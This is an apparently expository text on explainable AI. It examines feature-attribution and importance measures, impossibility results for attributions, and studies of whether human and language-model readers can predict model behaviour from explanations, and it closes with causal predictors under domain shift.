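| interventional SAGE | −0.25 | 0 |
| observational SAGE | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The bonus scores zero, although the model cannot predict accurately without it, because its effects on the error average to zero. If the program reveals the bonus first, the model subtracts it from an average income that never included it, and the error rises from 1 to 2. If the program reveals the bonus last, the model subtracts it from the stated income as intended, and the error falls from 1 to 0.

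Suppose an applicant has a regular salary of 70 and a bonus of 10, in thousands of dollars, where the averages are 60 and 5. Her stated income is 80 and her score is 70. The interventional attributions are 80 − 65 = 15 for stated income and −(10 − 5) = −5 for the bonus. The lender could truthfully tell her that the number in the bonus field lowered her score by 5 points. She might well conclude that she would have been better off without the bonus, but she would then have stated an income of 70 and a bonus of 0, and her score would still have been 70. A loan officer might also wrongly conclude that people with bonuses are worse at repaying.

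### Is it a mistake to credit the bonus?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) propose that a method should rate an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Their medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Doctors who see age near the top of a list of important inputs may believe that the disease is more common in older people, or distrust a good model because they know that it isn't.

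*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a more general version. The outcome is +1 or −1, the first input is the outcome plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noises have correlation c and standard deviations s1 and s2. For every unit of weight on the first input, the best possible classifier puts −c × s1/s2 on the second. If c is 0.8 and s1 is three times s2, the useless-looking input has 2.4 times the weight of the informative one in magnitude, so looking only at the top of the ranking would not solve the problem.

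Wilming and colleagues then worked out how much importance popular methods give the second input. Permutation importance, both the interventional and observational versions of SHAP, and integrated gradients all give it nonzero importance whenever the noises are correlated. Counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change that would flip a decision, also change it. A few methods give it zero importance, including one that computes the covariance between each input and the score. In the loan example, that covariance is zero because the score equals the regular salary, which is independent of the bonus.

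Requiring an important input to be associated with the outcome excludes inputs that are predictive only in combination, a problem that doesn't arise in the linear examples. Suppose borrowers repay exactly when their salary and their loan are in the same currency, and all four combinations of dollars and euros are equally common. A lender can't predict repayment any better from one currency alone, but can predict it perfectly from both. By the standard of Haufe and colleagues, neither currency could be important, and the covariance method would give zero to both. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear case and that interactions need further work.

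Crediting the bonus can also be defended on the grounds that the model uses it. A developer who wants to shorten the form needs to know that deleting this field would raise the error to 0.5, and for that purpose crediting the bonus is correct. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer may want a list of the inputs the model uses, so as to prune the rest. An earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also distinguishes an input's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, but argues that only inputs with such a relation should count as important.

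The reply works less well for an auditor. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model that puts weight on sex may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another input. The two models call for opposite responses, but an attribution to the sex field doesn't distinguish them. Even the word "use" is ambiguous. The loan score changes if a clerk edits the bonus field, but it has no statistical relation to the size of the bonus and doesn't change if an employer pays a larger one.

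A common test of attributions cannot settle the argument. It removes the inputs that a method ranks highest and checks whether the model's accuracy falls. Removing a suppressor reduces accuracy, so a method that credits suppressors passes. That is good evidence for the developer's purpose, but it doesn't show that the input is related to the outcome.

### What a zero means

The measures also detect different associations. An input may be informative about the outcome by itself or only in combination with other inputs, or it may repeat information the others already contain. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) works out what can be concluded about these associations from each measure. The table below combines its results with what follows from the formulas. An "ideal" model makes the best possible prediction from its inputs.

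| Measure | If it is not zero | If it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| permutation | the model responds to the input | shuffling costs no accuracy, but the input may still move scores |
| conditional permutation | the input has information about the outcome that the others lack | the model gains nothing from such information, perhaps because it missed it |
| leave-one-out | for ideal models, the input has information that the others lack | a retrained model does equally well, perhaps by using a near-copy |
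| interventional SAGE | the model responds to the input | the model ignores the input, or harm and benefit cancel |
| observational SAGE | for an ideal model, the input is informative alone or alongside some set of others | for an ideal model and a suitable loss, it is informative in no combination |

The "suitable loss" is cross-entropy, which scores the whole predicted distribution of outcomes, whereas squared error is minimised by predicting the average correctly. Suppose self-employed applicants repay as much as employees on average, but less predictably. A model that minimises squared error doesn't need employment status, so every measure gives that input zero, even though it is informative about risk. Ewald and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a zero doesn't prove the input is independent of the outcome, even when the model is the best possible for its loss.

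Researchers disagree about whether permutation importance can show what an input adds to the others. Ewald and colleagues link it to an input's association with the outcome when nothing else is known, and consider it unsuitable for this purpose. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that an importance measure should be zero exactly when an input adds no information to the others, and show that permutation importance meets this requirement for an ideal model. Such a model ignores redundant inputs, so shuffling them doesn't reduce its accuracy.

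The small examples support what Reyero Lobo and colleagues say about ideal models. On its own, the bonus is unrelated to repayment, yet its permutation importance is 2. The opposite happens with the lender that scores people by income and ignores their neighbourhood. If repayment depends only on income, neighbourhood is still associated with repayment, but its permutation importance is 0.

Observational SAGE, by contrast, gives the neighbourhood 32% of the credit. With a correlation of 0.8, the neighbourhood alone would provide 0.8² = 64% of the accuracy that income provides, but it adds nothing once income is known. SAGE averages these two contributions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this a false discovery, since the lender would lose no accuracy by deleting the field. Covert and colleagues knew that SAGE could credit unused inputs and thought this might sometimes be desirable. It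 could help a lender find fields to use in place of income if income became unavailable.

The bonus is a counterexample to Reyero Lobo and colleagues' claim that interventional SAGE is zero only when an input adds no information to the others. The bonus has an interventional SAGE of 0, even though the model is ideal and the bonus adds a great deal of information to stated income. A zero on this measure is therefore not enough to justify deleting an input.

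The two proposed standards also conflict on the bonus, so no importance measure can satisfy both. Haufe and colleagues require its importance to be zero because it has no association with repayment. Reyero Lobo and colleagues require its importance to be above zero because removing the field makes predictions worse.

### Correlated inputs

When inputs are strongly correlated, real models can have flaws that ordinary test data don't reveal. In the simplest example from Ewald and colleagues, two inputs are identical, the outcome is unrelated to either, and the model subtracts one from the other. Its score is therefore always 0, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling one input makes the two differ and raises the squared error from 1 to 3. Both inputs therefore have a permutation importance of 2, even though the model's score never changes on real data.

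Trained models can have the same flaw. Ewald and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with five inputs, two of which were nearly identical and irrelevant to the outcome. They fitted a linear model with interactions, which predicted very well, with a squared error of 0.0103 on test data. The fitted formula included 0.36 × X1 − 0.36 × X2 for the irrelevant pair. These terms almost cancel on real cases, because X1 and X2 are nearly equal. Shuffling either input breaks that match, and these terms alone then add about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to the error, 25 times the original error. Permutation importance therefore marked both inputs as relevant.

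This doesn't refute Reyero Lobo and colleagues' theorem, which is about ideal models and excludes exact duplicates. They also tested several kinds of trained model. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and ten inputs, where neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.6, permutation importance correctly gave an irrelevant input a score of about zero. Ewald's irrelevant pair was much more strongly correlated, at above 0.999. In practice, it matters how far a particular model is from the ideal, and high accuracy on ordinary test data may not show this. Burk and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the aim is to describe one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the true relationship between inputs and outcome. The 0.36 correctly describes the fitted model but is wrong as a description of the true relationship.

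The impossible cases that shuffling creates can also distort the results. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interactions to the Boston house price dataset. The permutation importance of ZN, a measure of how much land is zoned for large lots, was about 220, the highest of any input. The variance of the prices was 84, so shuffling ZN made the model much worse than guessing the average price for every house.

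They then restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations. One method reduced the importance of ZN from 220 to 0.72, making tax rates and access to highways the most important inputs. Another reduced ZN's importance only to 54. These drops are good evidence that most of the original 220 came from impossible houses, but the gap between 0.72 and 54 shows that the result also depends on how the analyst defines a realistic house. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was much less affected by the problem on the same data.

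Restricting the shuffling also changes what the importance score measures. In another test by Borgonovo and colleagues, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, and the first two had equal weights. When all the inputs were independent, the correct importance of each of the first two was 0.167. When those two had a correlation of 0.9, it fell to 0.033, although the formula for the outcome was the same. This is because each now carried little information that the other didn't. With unrestricted shuffling, their importance stayed near 0.167 for a linear model and a neural network, and rose for a random forest.

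Leave-one-out measures have the same property, and under squared error Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that conditional permutation importance is exactly twice leave-one-out importance for an ideal model. The bonus, for example, has a conditional permutation importance of 1 and a leave-one-out importance of 0.5. If a form recorded income twice, both measures would give each copy zero. A lender could safely delete either copy, but deleting both because each scored zero would make the model much less accurate. SAGE would divide the credit equally between the copies, which better reflects the value of income but doesn't show whether the form needs both fields.

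Burk and colleagues note that these numbers, like output attributions, do not measure how changing an input in the real world would affect the outcome. The model relies on the bonus field, but paying someone a larger bonus would not improve repayment.

### Explaining the error instead of the score

The measures above describe a model's accuracy over many cases, while a loss attribution describes it for one case. It applies the Shapley formula to the loss on that case, so a positive number means the input increased the loss. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE is the average of these attributions over all cases, with the sign reversed.

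Two applicants in the phone-digit example both have X1 = 1 and X3 = 2. Both score 2, and each input has an output attribution of 1. The first applicant's outcome is 3. Revealing the digit reduces her squared error from 9 to 4 if it comes first and from 4 to 1 if it comes after income, so its loss attribution, the average of the two changes, is −4. The second applicant's outcome is 0. Revealing the digit raises his error from 0 to 1 if it comes first and from 1 to 4 if it comes after income, so its loss attribution is +2. The digit was useless for predicting either outcome, and it moved the score towards the first and away from the second by chance.

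Loss attributions are more useful when the errors have a pattern. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a model to predict deaths from US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. In two of the three test rounds, they converted people's weight from kilograms to pounds to imitate a data-entry error. The output attributions for weight kept the same general shape, so someone who didn't already know which rounds to compare could easily have missed the error. Among people who had died, the loss attributions showed that the inflated weights were causing many of the model's mistakes.

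The fault was hard to see among survivors because the model treated a higher weight as a sign of lower risk, so the wrong unit made it more confident that they would live. A corrupted input can improve measured accuracy for one group while reducing it for another, and an average over both may hide the problem.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee also found a problem they hadn't planted. Blood lead level had similar output attributions in the old and new surveys, but it added much more to the loss in the new ones. To check this, they removed the lead measurement for the ten people in each period whose predictions it had apparently hurt most, and the error changed more in the later period. This supports the diagnosis, but the check covered only ten people per period and doesn't explain why lead had become a worse predictor.

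In a broader test, they removed inputs from the model in the order given by each kind of attribution. Removing the inputs that had pushed predictions up made the model less accurate, and so did removing the ones that had pushed predictions down. Removing the inputs with positive loss attributions made it more accurate. This confirms that output attributions don't separate helpful inputs from harmful ones. It doesn't provide a way to build a better model, because calculating the loss attributions required the correct answers, just as the digit's −4 and +2 depended on knowing what each applicant would repay. A lender that accidentally switched its income field from annual to monthly pay could see the change in its scores the same day, but it would have to wait for repayments and defaults before it could use loss attributions to measure how much the mistake had increased the model's error.

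## Do explanations help anyone predict what the model will do next?

If an explanation conveys how a model works, people who have it should predict the model's outputs better than people who don't. Researchers call an observer's success at this simulatability. It is a convenient test of explanations because anyone who can run the model can check a prediction immediately. Someone predicting a credit model's next score, for example, doesn't have to wait to see whether the borrower repays. Explanations often do badly on this test, partly because a correct attribution can leave it unclear whether the score will rise or fall.

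### One attribution, opposite forecasts

Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, and five incomes (in thousands of dollars) are equally common. Here are three models it might use:

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 55 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| 65 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 75 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 85 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
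| attribution at 75 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

An applicant earns 75 and scores 0.8. Under model A the average score is 0.5, so her income has an attribution of +0.3. Interventional, observational and causal Shapley values all give this figure, because income is the only input and there are no others to fill in. The lender can truthfully tell her that her income raised her score above the average, but a raise to 85 would lower her score to 0.6, because model A's scores fall as income rises around her level.

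Model B gives her the same score and attribution as model A, but the raise would increase her score to 0.9. Model C gives the same scores as model A to everyone who earns 65 or more, so the raise would again lower her score by 0.2, but her attribution is zero. The effect of a raise depends on the scores just above 75, and a comparison with the average gives very little information about those scores.

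### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score:

Σ φ(j) = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Linearity applies to models that add up a separate function of each input. It requires the attribution of input j to be the same as if the model consisted of that input's function alone. Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Observational Shapley values break linearity because they can credit a neighbourhood that the model doesn't use. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, though they still fail in the table above.

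The theorem treats forecasting as a choice between two descriptions of the model. One might be "the score rises if this input goes up a little" and the other "the score falls". A user sees the attributions and nothing else, and chooses by any rule she likes, including one that involves flipping coins. Her rule's specificity is the probability that she accepts the first description when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that she accepts the second when that one is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the description. The theorem states that

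specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attributions and picks the second description with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. So no rule based on the attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing.

This requires two assumptions. First, some of the comparison population must lie outside the small range of values the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour inside that range, the class of possible models must include models that behave that way there and follow two straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption, because the most common kind computes functions made of many linear pieces.

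The proof uses models that respond only to input j. Completeness and linearity then give every other input an attribution of zero. If q is the share of the population outside the range, the attribution of input j is

φ(j) = f(x) − (1 − q) × (average score inside) − q × (average score outside).

The behaviour in question fixes the first two terms. The last term can take any value, because tilting the lines outside the range moves that average up or down as far as necessary. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical attributions, as models A and B do. Whatever rule the user follows, she answers "falling" with the same probability r for both, so her specificity is at most 1 − r and her sensitivity at most r.

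The result applies directly to recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower an input. It also applies to checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer-trial eligibility rules that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on survival. Model C is a counterexample to that kind of inference.

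A theorem about the worst case might not matter for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and picked 20 test cases at random. For each case, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, up and down, and recorded the outputs. This showed whether raising the input led to higher outputs than lowering it, and whether the model was unusually sensitive to the input. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using 40 cut-offs for what counted as a large attribution.

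Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. These included the plain gradient, which is the slope of the model's score at the case being explained, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of that case. On images, no method did much better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a local slope to predict their behavior well.

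The questions favoured local methods because they were about small changes. An attribution of +0.3 still correctly gives how far the applicant's score is from the average, but it can be misleading about direction even for very simple curves. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for curves of the form a × xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, the attribution at x = 1 can have the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

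### Asking the model directly

A lender that wants to know what a raise would do can type 85 into the income field and read the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and work out how many queries it needs. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and the user wants to know whether any change of up to δ moves the output by ε or more. She tries n random values. With a slope of at most L, a bump of height ε must have a base at least 2ε/L wide, so one random try lands on it with a probability of 2ε/(Lδ), and

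sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The specificity is 1, because a model that ignores the input never produces a change. If L is 1 and the user is looking for a 1% change in output from a 5% change in input, each try has a 0.4 probability of finding it, and the user finds it within five tries 92% of the time. The number of tries needed grows quickly when several inputs vary together. For the ten pixels of a watermark, the probability per try falls to 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

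Each query intervenes on the model's input, so querying the model is as causal as the attributions it replaces, without compressing the results into one number per input. However, it requires access to the model, which a lender has and an applicant usually doesn't.

### What the listener already knows

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which are too simple to meet the richness assumption. The refused applicant from the first example had attributions of 15 for income and 25 for her balance. Her income was 15 above average and her balance was 5 above. If she knows the formula is linear, she can divide each attribution by the matching difference to get the weights, 1 and 5, and then predict every future score exactly. If she doesn't know this, she can't tell from the attributions how a raise would change her score.

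Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, build a theory around this dependence on background knowledge. They start with all the models that a listener considers possible and that match the score she received. The explanation rules out some of these models. They call the explanation informative if, for some random batch of new cases, the remaining models cannot produce every pattern of outputs that the original set could.

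By this standard, even gradients are uninformative about new cases if the listener knows only that the model is smooth. Bilodeau and colleagues had shown that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but Günther and colleagues point out that those changes may be too small to reach any other real applicant. Their clearest example is a linear model with added wiggles that are too small to affect anyone's score noticeably but can make the slope at any one point take any value. Gradients become informative if the slope cannot change too quickly from one point to the next.

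Interventional Shapley values behave similarly for decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The values for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who match her exactly on at least one input. A tree with no limit on the number of questions can use one rule for those people and another for everyone else. The Shapley values are then uninformative, even if the model just adds up a separate tree for each input. They become informative if the listener knows a limit on the number of questions.

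Suppose a bank tells an applicant that $10,000 more in the account would secure a loan. The applicant would learn more if the bank also guaranteed that no smaller change would be enough, or that its scores change only gradually. Günther and colleagues recommend adding such facts to explanations. They also conjecture that explanations of single cases can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple.

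Here, an explanation counts as "informative" if it rules something out in principle, even if a loan officer could not work out what it rules out.

An explanation may also go out of date when the lender retrains its model. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining the same architecture on the same data from a different random starting point can flip the importance ranking of strongly correlated inputs up to half the time. An applicant told that income was her main problem could get a different explanation after retraining, even if nothing about lending has changed.

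### Tests with people

The theorems leave out the expectations that human readers bring, which could make an explanation more or less useful. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran an early set of careful tests and distinguished two tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version of that case.

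Earlier experiments had often made the task too easy. Some showed people an explanation of the same case whose output they had to predict, and many explanations reveal that output. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal asked people to predict outputs for cases other than those explained. They also measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations, and required an answer for every case. They balanced the cases the model got right with those it got wrong, because otherwise a person could have scored well by working out the true answer and assuming the model would give the same one.

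Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics gave over 2,100 responses. They predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people in census records by whether they earned more than $50,000. Each participant worked with one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, if-then rules, step-by-step edits that reversed the model's output, comparisons with a similar stored case, or a combination of all four.

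Only two results were clearly positive. On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average baseline of about 71%, but on the film reviews it gained only about one point. Comparisons with stored cases raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points from about 63%. Both gains had wide margins of error. They were also found among 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

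The students also rated the explanations, and they rated the combination among the best even though it did not clearly improve their predictions. Across the experiment, ratings did not predict how much an explanation would help with the counterfactual test. A lender that asks customers whether its letters are clear would therefore learn little about whether the letters help them anticipate its decisions.

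### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their answers in plain prose, which should be easier to use than a list of weights. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, by then an old model. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed its answer to a related question, both with and without its explanation of the first answer.

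Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be due to chance with only 100 judgements for each of seven types of follow-up question. Average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The volunteers' comments suggest that people tended to do well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up, and struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One volunteer read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than some other jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

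Hong and Roth also gave the task to two other language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger model's by about 15, far more than they helped people. On the questions that people had also answered, the language-model judge agreed with the human only about 60% of the time. Chance agreement on yes-or-no questions is around 50%, so the judge was a poor substitute for a human reader.

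The largest of these studies used only language models as readers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records about health, employment, income and other subjects into short descriptions and asked each model for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its judgement on a second record that differed in at most two features. There were 7,000 pairs of records. All except the moral dilemmas came from real data, which avoided absurd combinations of features.

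Their measure is

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the normalised gain is 20%, because the explanation has removed a fifth of the errors. All 18 models' explanations helped, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Perfect prediction was impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, this capped the normalised gain at about 78%, and its explanations achieved 36%.

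Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five readers into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader relying on that principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

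In a further experiment, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These replacements still produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the workings of the model being explained. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remainder, between 1.7 and 4.3 points of normalised gain, as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. The remainder was positive for all five families they tested, so the evidence for it is fairly good.

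The borrowed explanations may still have given the right causes, because two models that agree about a patient may have learned to rely on the same symptoms. But the explanations could also have helped readers by giving a sensible account of how anyone would judge the case, whether or not it described this model. Measuring how accurately readers predict the model cannot by itself distinguish these possibilities.

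### Sentences, words and reasoning

Researchers can also put attributions into prose and compare them with a model's own account. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using three small open models that answered questions about encyclopedia passages. They altered pieces of each passage and measured how the answer changed, then inserted the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template. For 1,204 pairs of questions, another language model, GPT-5-mini, tried to predict each model's exact answer to a different question about the same passage.

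| Explanation of the first answer | Change in exact predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| attributions rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| the model's justification after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| the model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The templated sentence and the single word both came from interventions on the model's input, so both had a causal basis. The word was nearly useless because a reader can't tell from it what the model would do with another question. Fluent rewriting did much worse than the stiff template.

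Step-by-step reasoning helped the most, but it may have done so partly by explaining the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed. The reader then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. One model's reasoning also helped predict the other models' answers. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, raised exact predictions by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the others, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over.

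The ranking also depends on the test. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, reasoning before an answer and justification after it helped language-model readers about equally. In the newer study, they also trained small models to imitate the originals, with and without explanations as extra training data. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation, and the large gains from influential sentences mostly did not carry over to this test.

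### Readers that skip the explanation

Using language models as readers is cheap, but they may solve the task themselves and ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reported signs of this in September. Its readers had to predict how a classifier would label texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier had labelled half of the texts correctly and half incorrectly.

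In one condition, the readers saw only a task description and the label names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. A reader who always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets these readers scored above 70%, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because they found the same texts confusing. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions only slightly. On one set of film reviews, they gave the true label almost every time, whatever explanation they received.

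Explanations of very different quality could produce the same score. When the labels were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". Readers averaged 71.2% with each. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

Hiding the labels behind names such as "Class 1" makes readers learn from the explanations what each class means, but Poché and colleagues showed that this fix creates another problem. They invented a worthless explanation that gave only the real name of each hidden class, and it beat every genuine explanation of the same type. Once readers knew that Class 1 meant surgeons, they could go back to classifying the biographies themselves.

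The two problems bias results in opposite directions. A good explanation may seem useless when labels are visible, because the reader already does well without it, while a bad one may seem excellent when labels are hidden. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's mistakes, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and including the worthless explanation as a comparison. Their readers were models with at most about 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering. Stronger models might use explanations better, but they might also be better at solving the task without them.

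Mayne and colleagues compared each reader's accuracy with and without the explanation, so the gains they measured hold despite this finding. But the finding makes it harder to know why accuracy rose. The explanation may have revealed the model's criteria, or it may have helped the reader solve the problem the way most models would.

### True reasons and useful ones

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, treats faithfulness to the model's computation, plausibility to readers and usefulness for a task as separate qualities. An explanation can be faithful without helping anyone predict the model's behaviour, or help without being faithful.

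A complete causal account of a model is the model itself, written out in full. A decision tree with up to 20 yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints. A computer could use a list of the rules for all of them to predict every decision exactly, including how changing any input would affect it, but the list would be too long for a loan officer to use. Summaries such as attributions are short enough to read because they leave out most of the rules, and the omitted rules may be the ones that determine how a raise would affect an applicant's loan decision.

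In the other direction, consider again the lender that scores people by income and ignores their neighbourhood, when the two have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that it approves everyone with an above-average income, but tells its staff that it approves people from above-average neighbourhoods. This reason is false. If both inputs follow bell curves, though, it correctly predicts the decision for

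1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 80%

of applicants. In a forward simulation test with ordinary applicants, the false reason would do far better than chance, and might well beat a true one that was harder to apply.

Counterfactual simulation would show that the neighbourhood explanation is false. If a tester changed an applicant's neighbourhood from above average to below average and kept her income the same, staff who believed the explanation would predict a different decision every time, and they would always be wrong. A branch manager could still use the explanation to estimate how many of tomorrow's applicants will get loans, but an applicant who moved to a better area because of it would find her score unchanged.

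## Do models built on causes stay accurate in new places?

Some correlations in a lender's records from one city may not hold in another. Many researchers have therefore recommended causal predictors, which are models trained only on features believed to cause the outcome. They reason that a cause should work in much the same way everywhere, while other correlations depend on local habits. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, give an example from hospitals. Vasopressor drugs raise blood pressure wherever doctors use them. Patients who receive them are also more likely to die, because doctors give them to the sickest patients. That correlation can change when a hospital changes its treatment policy.

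The reasoning is sound under certain assumptions, but on most of the real datasets researchers have tried, models trained only on causes have been less accurate in new places than models trained on all available variables.

### A guarantee about the worst case

Suppose that

outcome = f(causes) + noise,

where the noise averages zero, has variance σ² and is unrelated to the features. Now imagine that someone can set every feature to any values a. A model g then has an expected squared error of (f(a) − g(a))² + σ², so

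worst-case error of g = σ² + the largest possible value of (f(a) − g(a))².

The second term is zero only if g equals f, so a predictor that uses all the direct causes in the right way has the smallest worst-case error. This is called a minimax result. A model that also relies on an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom of a disease, can have arbitrarily large errors, because someone could set the symptom to an extreme value without changing the disease.

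The guarantee requires the model's inputs to include every direct cause of the outcome. The process that produces the outcome must also be the same in the new place, and the new place may differ from the old one only through interventions on the features. Even then, the guarantee concerns only worst-case error. In a hospital where nobody has interfered with the symptom, a model that uses it may have an error well below σ². In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) do not dispute the theorem, but they question how often its assumptions are realistic.

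### How much has to change

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, use a small simulation to show when a causal predictor wins. In a version with two inputs,

outcome = X + s × R + noise,

where X, R and the noise are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. X might be income, which we assume causes repayment. R might be how far an applicant lives from the city centre. Distance doesn't cause repayment, but in the lender's home city people with savings tend to live in the suburbs, so s is 1 there. In another city they might live in the centre, which would make s negative.

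A model trained at home on both inputs learns to predict X + R. In a city with a different s, its error is (s − 1) × R + noise, so its squared error is (s − 1)² + 1. A model trained on X alone predicts X, so its squared error is s² + 1.

| s in the new city | Error using X and R | Error using only X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

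The causal predictor is more accurate only when s falls below one half, meaning the correlation has lost more than half its strength. At s = 0.8, the model with both inputs has become slightly worse and the causal one has improved, but the model with both inputs is still much more accurate. A lender that looked only at which model's accuracy had dropped would therefore choose the less accurate model.

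The causal predictor can also do badly in some cities. If s rose to 2, its error would be 5, compared with 2 for the other model. The guarantee doesn't apply here because R is a proxy for savings, a cause of repayment that the form doesn't record.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested causal predictors on 16 tasks, such as predicting a person's income, a diagnosis of diabetes, or whether someone votes. Each dataset covered several domains, meaning different places, periods or populations. They trained models on data from some domains and tested them on data from another.

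They sorted the features by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The arguably causal features included all the causal ones, features that could plausibly affect the outcome, and features that could both affect the outcome and be affected by it. They called a feature anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

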